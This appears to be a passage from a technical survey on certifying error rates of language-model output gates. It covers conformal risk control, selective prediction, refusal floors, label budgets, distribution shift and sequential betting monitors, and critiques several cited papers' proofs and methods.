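Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, keep the original losses and choose the most lenient threshold at which

Σ (Eᵢ − α) ≤ −1,

summing over the accepted labelled cases. With k errors the gate needs at least (k + 1)/α accepted cases. For a 1 percent target that means 100 cases with no errors or 200 with one, compared with 299 and 473 under the exact bound for a fixed gate.

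The paper claims a finite-sample guarantee with no slack: the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over samples, is at most α. A counterexample with α set to 1 percent shows that this is false. Suppose the scores are random, so that 2 percent of answers are wrong at every score. With 100 labelled cases, the rule accepts answers only if all 100 are correct, which happens 13 percent of the time. The answers it then accepts are still wrong 2 percent of the time, twice the target.

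The proof wrongly treats the next case as interchangeable with the labelled ones, even though the threshold was fitted to the labelled ones alone. The standard proof avoids this error by relying on monotonicity, which this loss lacks.

Replacing −1 with another constant would not help. If scores are random and the error rate is slightly above α, every gate that accepts anything has an accepted error rate above α, so a valid rule would have to refuse everything, whatever the labels are. Such a system can produce any pattern of right and wrong labels, including a perfect one, so a rule with this guarantee for every possible system would never accept anything. High-probability certificates avoid this problem because they are allowed to pass a bad gate with probability δ.

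The LEC rule can still work well on average with large samples. On a set of about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, half of them used for calibration, one model's accepted answers had an average error rate of 4.97 percent against a 5 percent target. On trivia questions with the same target, LEC accepted 72 percent of another model's correct answers, while the exact bound accepted 62 percent. Wang and colleagues also apply the rule to systems that pass difficult questions to a second model, which a later section covers.

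### Guarantees with explicit slack

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that Steps 1 and 2 of the standard proof don't use monotonicity. The rest of the proof needs a bound on how much the loss on a case increases, on average, when that case is left out of fitting the threshold. If the average increase is at most β, the expected loss is at most α + β. For monotone losses β is zero, which gives the original guarantee.

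For a gate, Angelopoulos proves that

β ≤ 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold moves when someone removes one case. The theorem is valid for finite samples, but the slack is large at strict targets. Removing a wrong answer frees 0.99 in the running total. If 5 percent of answers near the threshold are wrong, each further answer uses up 0.04 on average, so the threshold moves by about 25 places. With 1,000 labelled cases, the bound on β is then about 4.9 percentage points, nearly five times the target.

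Even this understates the slack in the accepted error rate. The bound applies to the average of A(E − α) over all traffic, so the company must divide β by the coverage to get the excess among accepted answers. At 20 percent coverage, a β of 4.9 points becomes an excess of about 25 points. The paper's corollary for selective classification leaves out this division.

The actual instability may be far below the bound, so Angelopoulos estimates β by resampling the labelled data and removing cases one at a time. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labelled images and a 10 percent error target, the estimate was 0.6 percentage points. That is small relative to a 10 percent target but would be more than half of a 1 percent target, even before dividing by coverage. Angelopoulos leaves open whether the resampling estimate is always valid, so a gate that relies on it has only an approximate guarantee.

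*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives a slack term that the company can calculate in advance. The term requires independent cases and a fixed grid of thresholds, and its size depends only on the number of thresholds, the number of labels and the range of the loss. With 100 thresholds, the slack is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 labels, 1.8 points for 10,000 and 0.56 points for 100,000. For the accepted error rate, the company again has to divide the slack by coverage, so at 20 percent coverage, 100,000 labels leave a slack of 2.8 points.

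Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the standard rule's slack can't shrink faster than this rate. Their worst case lets the losses vary independently from one threshold to the next, but a gate's thresholds are nested, so a typical gate probably has less slack.

### Calibration that is valid only in the limit

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, prove an asymptotic guarantee rather than a finite-sample one. Their method requires the running average of A(E − α) over the whole labelled sample to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. This prevents a chance dip in the observed error rate over a narrow range of thresholds from determining the choice. As the number of labels grows without limit, the error rate among accepted outputs settles at or below α, provided coverage does not shrink to zero.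 The theorem does not bound how far the error rate could exceed α with 1,000 labels or any other finite number, and Lin and Dong warn against presenting it as a finite-sample result.

A more basic problem is that the published rule adds a safety margin of (1 − α)/(n + 1) at every threshold, even one so strict that it accepts only one labelled case. If that case is correct, it offsets only α/n, which is less than the margin unless α is close to one half or higher. As printed, the rule therefore accepts nothing at a 1 percent target. Lin and Dong report accepting 46 percent of answers on a conversational dataset at a 15 percent target, so their experiments must have used a different version, and their results are little evidence of how the published rule performs.

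### Selecting outputs from a batch

Conformal selection controls the share of errors among accepted outputs without any slack, by changing what it averages. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed it for choosing job candidates or drug molecules from a large pool. It limits the *false discovery rate*,

E[ wrong outputs selected / max(outputs selected, 1) ] ≤ α,

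where the expectation averages over labelled samples and new batches. A batch with nothing selected counts as having an error share of zero.

Jin and Candès show why a guarantee averaged over all cases is not enough here. In one drug dataset, only 3 percent of molecules were active. They used standard conformal prediction, which gives each molecule a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. They then selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". When that probability was 99 percent, more than 35 percent of the selected molecules were inactive, and when it was 90 percent, about 80 percent were. The error rate across all molecules was as promised, but the errors were concentrated among the few selected.

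Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, apply conformal selection to the outputs of language and vision models. They use some of the labelled cases to train the score and the other n to calibrate the selection. Each new output j with score sⱼ then gets a p-value:

pⱼ = (1 + number of labelled cases that are wrong and score at least sⱼ) / (n + 1).

The chance that a new output is wrong and has a p-value of u or less is at most u, by the same argument as for the 99 drafts.

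The next step is the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. It sorts the m p-values in the batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and selects the k outputs with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the support desk has 999 labelled drafts and a new batch of 10,000, of which 2,000 score at least 0.9. If one labelled draft scoring at least 0.9 is wrong, each of those 2,000 new drafts has a p-value of at most 2/1,000, or 0.2 percent. The limit for selecting 2,000 drafts is 1 percent × 2,000/10,000, also 0.2 percent, so the procedure selects at least those 2,000. In effect, this amounts to estimating that at most 0.2 percent of the batch, or 20 drafts, are wrong and score at least 0.9, which is 1 percent of the 2,000 selected.

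With a batch of one, the false discovery rate is just the probability of accepting a wrong draft, and the procedure is identical to conformal risk control for the joint error rate. It accepts the draft if (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of wrong labelled drafts that score at least as high. With larger batches, the procedure can compare expected errors with the number of outputs selected. The company must then score the whole batch before accepting any outputs, so the method suits overnight document processing better than live chat.

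Gui and colleagues use the method to select X-ray reports that are close enough to what a human expert would have written, so that only the rest need an expert's attention. They also test it on question answering, where an answer counts as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer. The guarantee applies to whichever criterion the user chooses, even a lenient one.

Counting empty selections as zero can also hide the error rate of the selections the company uses. In the earlier example with random scores and a 2 percent error rate, a large batch and 99 labelled cases lead to a selection about 13.5 percent of the time. The false discovery rate is then 13.5 percent × 2 percent, or 0.27 percent. This is well below 1 percent, but about 2 percent of each selection the company uses is wrong. If the company reuses the same labelled cases for every batch, one lucky sample can lead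 to such selections week after week.

### When an average is enough

A guarantee on the average suits the vendor described earlier, which is responsible for its total number of mistakes. Suppose it calibrates gates for 200 clients with equal traffic, each from its own 99 labelled drafts. One gate's joint error rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, but the average over all 200 has a standard deviation of 0.07 points, so the vendor can be confident that close to 1 percent of all traffic will end in a wrong answer. About 74 clients will still have a gate with a joint error rate above 1 percent, and about 27 will have one above 2 percent. The vendor can use this guarantee to plan its refund budget, but it shouldn't promise each client a 1 percent rate.

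Whether an average guarantee is suitable also depends on the harm that errors cause. Jin and Candès justify using the false discovery rate in drug screening on the grounds that each false lead wastes a similar amount of follow-up work. Later experiments will expose the inactive molecules, so one bad shortlist mainly wastes money. An average guarantee is much less suitable when nobody checks the accepted outputs again, or when the harm grows faster than the number of errors.

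The support desk has one gate and one sample, so it should collect the 299 labels unless it changes its model so often that it has to recalibrate every week anyway. In that case, with 99 fresh labels a week, its average joint error rate over a year would have a mean of 1 percent and a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, although the weekly rate would exceed 2 percent in about seven of the 52 weeks.

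## How much a gate must refuse to meet its target

A gate with a valid certificate may still refuse nearly every output. The model's error rate alone makes some of these refusals necessary, so no score or statistical method can avoid them.

### The refusal floor

Let μ be the model's error rate before gating and c the gate's coverage. If the gate meets its target, the wrong outputs it accepts make up at most cα of all traffic. The wrong outputs it refuses make up at most 1 − c, because that is everything it refuses. Together these are all the wrong outputs, so

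μ ≤ cα + (1 − c), which gives 1 − c ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If 10 percent of all drafts are wrong and the target error rate among accepted drafts is 1 percent, the gate must refuse at least 0.09/0.99, or 9.1 percent, of all drafts. Of 10,000 drafts, 1,000 are wrong. The gate can meet the target with as few as 910 refusals, if every draft it refuses is wrong. It then accepts 9,090 drafts, of which 90 are wrong.

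Kotte recommends calculating this floor before trying to certify anything, since the calculation requires only an estimate of the base error rate. At a 10 percent target, the floors in Kotte's experiments range from zero to 78 percent. The floor was zero for extracting data into a structured format, where the average loss was 3 percent, and 78 percent for a set of open questions that the models got wrong 80 percent of the time. A better model lowers the floor. On a task of finding names in news articles, increasing the model's size from 3 to 72 billion parameters cut the base error from 42 to 24 percent and the floor from 36 to 16 percent.

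With graded losses, the floor can be higher. If no output can have a loss above M, refusing one removes at most M from the total loss, and the floor becomes (μ − α)/(M − α). With M = 0.5, the floor in the example rises from 9.1 to 18.4 percent.

### What an imperfect score adds

A gate reaches the floor only if its score ranks correct drafts above wrong ones. Suppose a real score sorts the same 10,000 drafts as follows.

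| Drafts, highest score first | Wrong | Error rate in this group | Error rate if the gate accepts everything down to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,001–4,000 | 24 | 1.2% | 0.85% |
| 4,001–6,000 | 86 | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 6,001–8,000 | 230 | 11.5% | 4.4% |
| 8,001–10,000 | 650 | 32.5% | 10.0% |

This score ranks outputs fairly well. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, is 0.83. The best score in Kotte's question-answering experiments reached 0.82.

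If errors occur evenly within each group, the gate can accept about 4,180 drafts before its error rate passes 1 percent. It refuses the other 58 percent, which is more than six times the floor. About 4,860 of the refused drafts are correct.

### Confident mistakes

Suppose 20 of the wrong drafts in the bottom group swap places with 20 correct drafts in the top group. This could happen if the model confidently repeats a refund rule that the company has dropped. The top group then contains 30 errors, and the lowest error rate at any threshold is 54/4,000, or 1.35 percent. The gate can no longer meet a 1 percent target without refusing everything, although the AUROC has fallen only from 0.83 to 0.81.

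*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in small language models. One of the scores it tests, semantic entropy, measures how much several sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. When a Qwen model answered trivia questions, many answers, both correct and wrong, had an entropy of exactly zero. No threshold can separate these answers, even though the score's AUROC was 0.84. On biomedical questions answered by another model, gates based on entropy could not get the error rate below 15 percent at any useful coverage, and thresholds tuned to stricter targets missed them by a wide margin.

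Adding information to a gate's score can help when moving the threshold does not. Phillips and colleagues combined entropy with a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. The combined score brought error rates closer to strict targets in most of their tests, but not reliably with semantic entropy on the hardest medical dataset.

### Too few labels

With the original score, without the 20 swapped drafts, the company could accept 42 percent of drafts if it knew the true error rate at every threshold. With a finite sample, it needs a margin below the 1 percent target. The gate that accepts the top 4,000 drafts has a true error rate of 0.85 percent, and at δ = 5 percent the company needs roughly 26,000 labelled accepted drafts for an 80 percent chance of certifying that gate at 1 percent. The gate that accepts the top 2,000 has a true error rate of 0.5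 percent and needs only 1,941 for the same chance. A company that can label only about 2,000 accepted drafts will therefore choose the stricter gate and refuse 80 percent of drafts.

Of those 80 percentage points, 9 come from the model's base error, 49 from the imperfect ranking and 22 from the shortage of labels. More labels or a tighter bound can recover at most those 22 points. Recovering more would mean certifying a gate whose error rate is above the target. Certifying groups separately makes the label shortage worse.

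Rabanser and Papernot similarly attribute the gap between a real classifier and a perfectly ordered one to unpredictable labels, a model too limited for the task, bad ranking, sampling noise, and a remainder that includes changed conditions. Only the sampling noise term shrinks as the evaluation sample size n grows, in proportion to 1/√n.

With fewer labelled examples, a gate leaves more of its permitted error unused. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the exact binomial bound at δ = 5 percent to choose a threshold for question answering. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a 15 percent target, the accepted answers had an average error rate of 12.6 percent on test questions when the threshold was chosen with 1,000 labelled trivia questions. With 200 labels the rate was 10.2 percent, so the unused margin roughly doubled.

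With 5,478 labels, the margin on multiple-choice common-sense questions was only 0.8 points. The model got about 16.5 percent of these questions wrong, so a perfect gate would have refused less than 2 percent of them. The actual gate kept 85 percent of the correct answers.

That figure is hard to compare with others, because Wang and colleagues count a trial as keeping no correct answers if its test error exceeds the target. This penalises any method whose error rate is meant to be close to the target. It probably explains why the looser Hoeffding bound sometimes kept more correct answers than the exact bound. It may also explain much of their method's advantage over the conformal alignment method of Gui and colleagues, which controls errors only on average and kept 49 percent. The tables and plots from Wang and colleagues give the mean and standard deviation of the error rate over 100 trials,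 but not how many trials exceeded the target, the relevant check on a high-probability guarantee.

### How often certification succeeds

Kotte's comparison of bounds also measures how often anyone can get a certificate. It covers six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and up to six scores, for a total of 179 combinations. Each was tested at targets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent, making 716 attempts. The failure probability was 10 percent, and each dataset had roughly 240 to 2,170 labelled cases for setting the threshold.

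| Bound | Certified, of 716 |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 94 (13.1%) |

Better bounds nearly doubled the number of certificates, but at least 87 percent of attempts still failed. Most successes came from easy cases. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 attempts with low variance in the loss, but only 8 of the other 628. Only structured data extraction, where the models rarely made mistakes, had such low variance on average. Even at a 40 percent target, the best bound certified 28 percent of the combinations for finding names, 19 percent for multiple-choice questions and 13 percent for open questions.

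Kotte also tried merging several scores into one. The merged score raised the AUROC by 0.004 on average but certified no combination that a single score had failed to certify. Phillips and colleagues had more success, perhaps because their classifier added a signal that the entropy scores lacked, whereas Kotte merged scores that had already failed individually.

In Kotte's tests, no gate certified with the first three bounds exceeded its target error rate on the test data in the main split, and only one combination did so over five splits. Kotte compared these gates with thresholds tuned on the same labelled data without a bound. At a 10 percent target, the uncertified thresholds exceeded the target in three to five of 40 settings (7.5 to 12.5 percent), while refusing about 85 to 87 percent of outputs. The certified gates refused only 7.5 percent on average, but that average leaves out every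 setting where certification failed, so it is not evidence that certified gates generally refuse fewer outputs.

Uncertified thresholds did much worse in the medical-image experiments of Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who set them by the observed error rate alone.

| Target | Uncertified thresholds over target | Certified thresholds over target |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 409 of 778 (53%) | 1 of 210 |
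| 10% | 350 of 514 (68%) | 0 of 34 |

Kotte's uncertified thresholds had average error rates of about 2 percent, so those rates could rise much further before exceeding a 10 percent target.

### Retraining the score or certifying the threshold

A hospital with a fixed number of labelled questions can use all of them to certify a threshold, or use some to improve the score first. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared these options for general-purpose models that answer questions about medical images. They left the answering models unchanged and retrained only the *probe*, a small network that uses a model's internal states to predict whether its answer is correct. The probe was first trained on everyday photographs.

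The table gives the share of test answers that each option certified at a 20 percent target and δ = 5 percent, averaged over five draws of labels. "Retrain" used half the labels to retrain the probe and half for certification.

| Dataset and model | Labels | Certify only | Retrain, then certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE (scans), five models together | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench (many image types), five models together | 2,500 | 0.4% | 9.3% |
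| PATH-VQA (pathology), five models together | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |
| SLAKE, InternVL3.5-14B | 1,000 | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| SLAKE, Qwen3-VL-8B | 500 | 48.7% | 5.1% |

On the pathology images, certification without retraining failed for every score tested at these label budgets, so the main problem was how the scores ranked the answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the original probe already ranked answers well, and retraining used half of a small sample that was needed for certification. A hospital between these two cases can use a smaller share of its labels for retraining. With 500 labels on SLAKE, retraining the probe on a quarter of them led to certification of 14.5 percent of the five models' answers on average, compared with 9.8 percent for an even split.

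Recalibrating the original score without reordering the answers can't help a single model's gate, but with several models it puts their scores on a common scale. On SLAKE, it raised the certified share from 6.8 to 15.0 percent, still far below the share that retraining achieved.

A higher AUROC alone did not predict which scores could be certified. On GMAI-MMBench, a classifier that combined the original probe's score with the text of the question had an AUROC of 0.705 and certified no answers. The retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.723 and certified 9.3 percent of answers. Certification depends on the error rate among the highest-scoring answers, but AUROC gives those answers no special weight.

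### From 20 percent to 1 percent

None of these experiments comes close to a 1 percent target. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested targets of 5, 10 and 20 percent and certified nothing at 5 percent. Kotte tested 5 to 40 percent, Phillips and colleagues tested 5 to 30 percent, and the text of *COIN* gives results for targets of 11 to 25 percent.

A stricter target makes every cause of refusal worse. InternVL3.5-14B gets about 28 percent of SLAKE questions wrong, so the minimum share of answers a gate must refuse rises from 10 percent at a 20 percent target to 27 percent at a 1 percent target. The score must also separate out a group of answers with far fewer errors, and a handful of wrong answers with high scores can rule out every threshold. The minimum error-free sample grows from 14 cases to 299 for a single gate, and to 757 with a correction for 100 thresholds. With that correction, the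 500 labels left after retraining on SLAKE could not have certified a 1 percent error rate even if every accepted answer had been correct.

The models in these experiments were all fairly small, and many of the tasks were hard for them, so the results don't show that a 1 percent target is unachievable in general. When the base error is low, a gate can meet that target and still accept most of its traffic, as in Brom's experiments with voice-assistant requests and Geifman and El-Yaniv's with small photographs.

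### Is a certificate useful if the gate accepts very little?

A valid certificate can be worthless if the gate accepts almost nothing, and the company can work out whether that is true of its gate. Suppose writing a reply by hand takes six minutes. At 2 percent coverage, the support desk's gate accepts 200 of its 10,000 weekly drafts and saves 20 hours a week. Checking the 720 answers for the first test in the earlier labelling plan takes 36 hours, which the gate saves in about two weeks. The saving is smaller if the accepted drafts answer easy questions that staff could deal with quickly. At 0.1 percent coverage, the gate accepts ten drafts a week, and collecting the 720 answers would take 72 weeks. By then the company will probably have changed the model, which would void the certificate.

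Higher coverage isn't always better either. Suppose a wrong answer costs as much as writing 100 replies by hand. Accepting drafts 2,001 to 4,000 in the earlier ranking would save the company from writing 2,000 replies, but the 24 errors among them would cost as much as writing 2,400. The company should accept only the top 2,000, even though accepting all 4,000 would also meet the 1 percent target. Kotte suggests setting the target to the cost of a refusal divided by the cost of an error, here 1 percent. But that ratio is the break-even chance of error for each additional draft, and a gate can meet it on average while accepting drafts whose own chance of error is well above it.

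When certification fails or coverage is too low, the labelled data can help the company decide what to do next. If the observed error rate is above the target even among the few hundred highest-scoring answers, more labels are unlikely to help, and the company needs a better model or score. If the observed rate is well below the target but its upper bound is still above it, labelling more cases may be enough. Loosening the threshold without a certificate would raise coverage immediately, but thresholds chosen that way missed their targets more than half the time in the medical-image experiments.

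## What happens when deployment differs from the labelled sample

Every certificate described so far assumes that future drafts come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. That assumption fails if customers start asking different questions, if the same questions start getting wrong answers, or if the company changes the system. It also fails if cases in the labelled sample repeat one another.

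### A changed mix of questions

Suppose 10.2 percent of the support desk's accepted answers about warranties are wrong, compared with 0.2 percent of its other accepted answers. The gate accepts one in five drafts of each kind. Then the company recalls a product, and warranty questions rise from 3 to 28 percent of traffic.

| Accepted answers per week | Before the recall | Wrong | After the recall | Wrong |
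|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranties | 60 | 6 | 560 | 57 |
| Everything else | 1,940 | 4 | 1,440 | 3 |
| Total | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) |

The accepted error rate rises sixfold, although the gate is the same and each kind of answer is as reliable as before. The gate still accepts 20 percent of drafts, so the company can't detect the problem by tracking the acceptance rate.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same.

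### Reweighting old labels for a known change

A company that knows how its traffic has changed can correct for it without new labels. Each labelled case gets a weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common input x was in the certification sample and q(x) is how common it is now. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) builds these weights into conformal prediction. For a gate, the reweighted estimate of the accepted error rate is

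Σ wᵢAᵢEᵢ / Σ wᵢAᵢ,

where A marks accepted cases and E marks wrong ones. In the example, each warranty answer gets a weight of 28/3, or 9.3, and each other answer 72/97, or 0.74. The ten old errors then count as about 59 out of 2,000, which correctly puts the new error rate near 3 percent.

This correction makes the estimate less reliable. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting in effect reduces the sample size. The usual measure of what remains is

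effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is about 635 for these 2,000 accepted answers. Even that is too optimistic here, because most of the errors are among the 60 heavily weighted warranty answers. The estimate actually varies about as much as one from 240 independent answers. If the company computes an exact bound for each kind of question and combines them, as described earlier for weighted samples, it can only claim an error rate of at most 6.1 percent.

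Priye and colleagues tested this kind of repair on gates that sort user requests by intent, with a 10 percent error target. They raised the share of requests that matched none of the system's intents to 30 percent. The original gates then had an error rate of 24.7 percent among accepted outputs. Resampling the labelled data using the known change in shares lowered the rate to 6.5 percent, but coverage was only 45.5 percent. When the researchers estimated the change with a classifier instead, coverage was 68.7 percent, but the error rate was 13.3 percent, above the target.

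### When the same score means something else

Suppose the company shortens its return period from 30 to 14 days without giving the model the new policy. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the model gives the same answers with the same scores, but some of those answers are now wrong.

Reweighting can't fix this. The input distribution has not changed, so q(x) equals p(x), every weight is 1, and the reweighted error rate equals the old one. Reweighting adjusts how much each old label counts, but it can't change a label from "correct" to "wrong", so someone has to check new answers.

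Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some high-confidence correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5 percent, recalibrating on fresh labels brought the accepted error rate back to 8.7 percent but roughly halved the coverage. At 10 percent severity, they could not certify any gate.

### Repeated cases

Clustered cases, like the receipt fields described earlier, can make a certificate far less reliable than it looks. Suppose 300 labelled answers come from 60 customers, each of whom asked five nearly identical questions, so that each customer's five answers are all right or all wrong. If the accepted error rate is 1 percent, such a sample contains no errors with probability

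0.99⁶⁰ = 55 percent.

A company that treats the answers as independent calculates a failure probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, and certifies a 1 percent error rate at δ = 5 percent, but the real failure probability is eleven times higher.

With less extreme clustering, a common approximation is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of cases per cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. With five answers per customer and ρ = 0.25, the 300 answers are worth about 150. The approximation describes how much an estimated error rate varies and doesn't make the exact bound valid. Drawing customers at random and labelling one answer from each does, although the bound then describes the average error rate per customer.

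### A changed model or prompt

The certificate no longer applies once the model is replaced, even by a better one. Suppose an update halves the share of wrong drafts from 10 to 5 percent but also makes the model more confident. Of 10,000 drafts, 7,000 now score at least 0.9, the old threshold, and 140 of those are wrong. The error rate among accepted drafts has risen from 0.5 to 2 percent because more wrong drafts now reach the threshold. Changes to the prompt, the documents the model consults or the scoring program can have the same effect.

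Gogulapati recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the image classifier and its settings so that anyone can check the system in use for such changes. The ShiftGuard study provides no evidence about how its gates behave under shift. Its code can corrupt test images, but Gogulapati did not test the gates on corrupted images and restricts the certificates to clean images from the same source. Gogulapati also warns that accuracy can change even on a new test set collected in nominally the same way.

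### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference moves the threshold in response to errors, so it needs no assumption about future traffic. Gibbs and Candès introduced it for prediction sets in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Applied to a gate, the update after each draft is

new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α),

where e is 1 if the gate accepted a wrong draft and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 1 percent and η = 0.05, an accepted error raises the threshold by 0.0495 and every other draft lowers it by 0.0005.

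Adding up the updates over T drafts gives

average of e = α + (final threshold − first threshold) / (ηT),

as long as the company lets the threshold move freely. If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because a gate that refuses everything makes no errors. The average therefore exceeds α by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), which is 0.21 percentage points after 10,000 drafts. This holds for any sequence of drafts, even one that changes without warning.

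This average is the joint error rate, so at 20 percent coverage, 5 percent of accepted answers can still be wrong. The method also needs a label for every accepted draft, which means 2,000 labels a week at the support desk.

The guarantee is weak over short periods. If a long run without errors has lowered the threshold to 0, the next 500 drafts can include up to 26 accepted errors. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a later version for prediction sets that keeps the error rate close to its target over local time intervals as well.

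The threshold keeps moving even if traffic never changes. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show that some of this movement results from holding the long-run average error rate close to its target. In a million drafts with independent errors at exactly 1 percent, the number of errors typically differs from the expected 10,000 by about 100. A rule that keeps the difference within about 21 has to offset this chance variation by accepting too much after a run with few errors and too little after a run with many. Gui, Barber and Ma prove that this effect is unavoidable when the permitted deviation in the total number of errors grows more slowly than √T, where T is the number of drafts. With a looser limit, a method can satisfy the long-run constraint on any data and still do about as well on stable data as ordinary conformal prediction.

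### The transfer experiment

Kotte tested static and adaptive thresholds by calibrating each model on one dataset and running it on another. Models for finding names were calibrated on news articles and run on social media or Wikipedia text, and models for answering questions were calibrated on trivia and run on questions people had typed into Google. The target was an average loss of 10 percent among accepted outputs.

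Static thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. The adaptive rule also missed it in 14 of 16 at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. In the two exceptions for each method, the gate refused everything or nearly everything.

The main reason is that the models did badly on the new data, with average losses of 40 to 84 percent before gating. The refusal floor from the previous section implies that even a gate with a perfect score would have had to refuse between 33 and 82 percent of outputs. The adaptive rule also controls the joint error rate, not the error rate among accepted outputs.

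Kotte's published update has the wrong sign, so the results are weaker evidence about adaptive inference than they seem. The update lowers the threshold after an accepted error, which lets in more outputs and probably more errors. This would explain why, when a small Qwen model was moved from news to social media, the gate ended up accepting 99 percent of outputs, with an average loss of 53 percent. In a milder test, with data split by order within each dataset, Kotte reports that adaptation cut misses from 15 of 25 to one, but the same doubt applies here too.

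The correct update would probably have missed the target too. If 53 percent of outputs are wrong and the score is uninformative, the correct rule ends up accepting about 19 percent of them. The joint error rate is then 10 percent, as intended, but 53 percent of accepted outputs are still wrong.

Kotte also tried a monitor that receives labels for refused outputs as well as accepted ones and refuses everything when it cannot certify a threshold. It did not miss the target in any of the 16 transfers, and it accepted 65 to 97 percent of outputs on easier data where the target was achievable. Kotte argues that the labels on refused outputs make the difference, since an opponent can defeat any gate that lacks them by making its first accepted output wrong. But the same opponent can defeat Kotte's monitor, because no gate has an output's label before accepting it. The monitor's bound covers past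 outputs, and a sudden change can still make the next one wrong.

### A monitor that can be checked after every label

The company can at least find out quickly that its error rate has risen. One way is to bet, with imaginary money, against the hypothesis that the accepted error rate is still at most α:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next label, choose a stake κ between 0 and 1/α.
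3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + κ(e − α), where e is 1 if the accepted answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at δ = 5 percent.

If the chance of an error is r, the expected multiplier is 1 + κ(r − α). This is at most 1 when r is at most α, so the bet doesn't make money on average. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. For example, if δ is 0.05 and the game stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, the average final wealth is still at most 1. If more than 5 percent of games reached 20, those games alone would push the average above 1.

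Kotte proves that this works when the monitor sees labels only for accepted outputs and the error rate varies from case to case, as long as the rate, given everything seen before, never exceeds α. Clustered cases can violate this condition and cause false alarms, because one wrong answer for a customer makes another wrong answer for the same customer more likely.

The best stake depends on the error rate the company wants to detect. For a rate of 3 percent, the best stake is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.02. Each wrong answer then triples the wealth, and each correct one reduces it by about 2 percent. Here is one possible run after the product recall.

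| Accepted answers labelled | Wrong so far | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 18 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 41 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 63 | 3 | 7.9 |
| 70 | 4 | 21.1 |

The alarm comes at the 70th label. This run is unusually quick, since at a true rate of 3 percent the alarm takes about 260 labels on average.

An ordinary binomial test is not valid for this kind of checking, for the same reason that the company can't keep adding labels until its gate passes. Suppose the company repeats the test after every label and raises an alarm whenever a true error rate of 1 percent would give less than a 5 percent chance of at least that many errors. The alarm then goes off if the first error comes within 5 answers, the second within 35 or the third within 82. A gate with an error rate of exactly 1 percent has about an 11 percent chance of setting off one of these false alarms, and the chance grows with further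 checks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses betting to build a *confidence sequence*, a range of plausible values that stays valid however often someone checks it. The range consists of every value against which a bet has not yet reached 1/δ.

### What continuous checking costs

The same method can issue certificates if the company bets in the other direction, multiplying its wealth by 1 + λ(α − e), where λ is the stake. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses such bets to update a system's settings safely as labels arrive. If the company chooses its stake to suit the true error rate, the average number of labels needed for a 1 percent limit and δ = 5 percent is roughly as follows.

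| Purpose | True accepted error rate | Average labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certify at most 1% | 0.2% | 620 |
| Certify at most 1% | 0.5% | 1,940 |
| Detect a rate above 1% | 2% | 830 |
| Detect a rate above 1% | 3% | 260 |

For certification, these averages are close to the 628 and 1,941 labels that a fixed test needs for an 80 percent chance of passing. But the company has to guess the error rate in advance to choose its stake. With the stake for a 0.2 percent error rate, an error-free sample needs 373 labels instead of 299, and if the true rate is 0.5 percent, the wealth barely grows. The company can hedge by dividing its starting wealth among several stakes.

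An alarm that runs for a long time can also become slower to react, because it loses wealth while the gate works well. After 500 labelled answers at an error rate of 0.5 percent, the typical wealth in the example is 0.0006. If the rate then jumps to 3 percent, the alarm takes about 820 more labels to go off, instead of 260. The company can fix this by starting a new bet every week. Each new bet adds its own chance of a false alarm, up to 5 percent for a gate exactly at the limit, unless the company divides δ among the bets.

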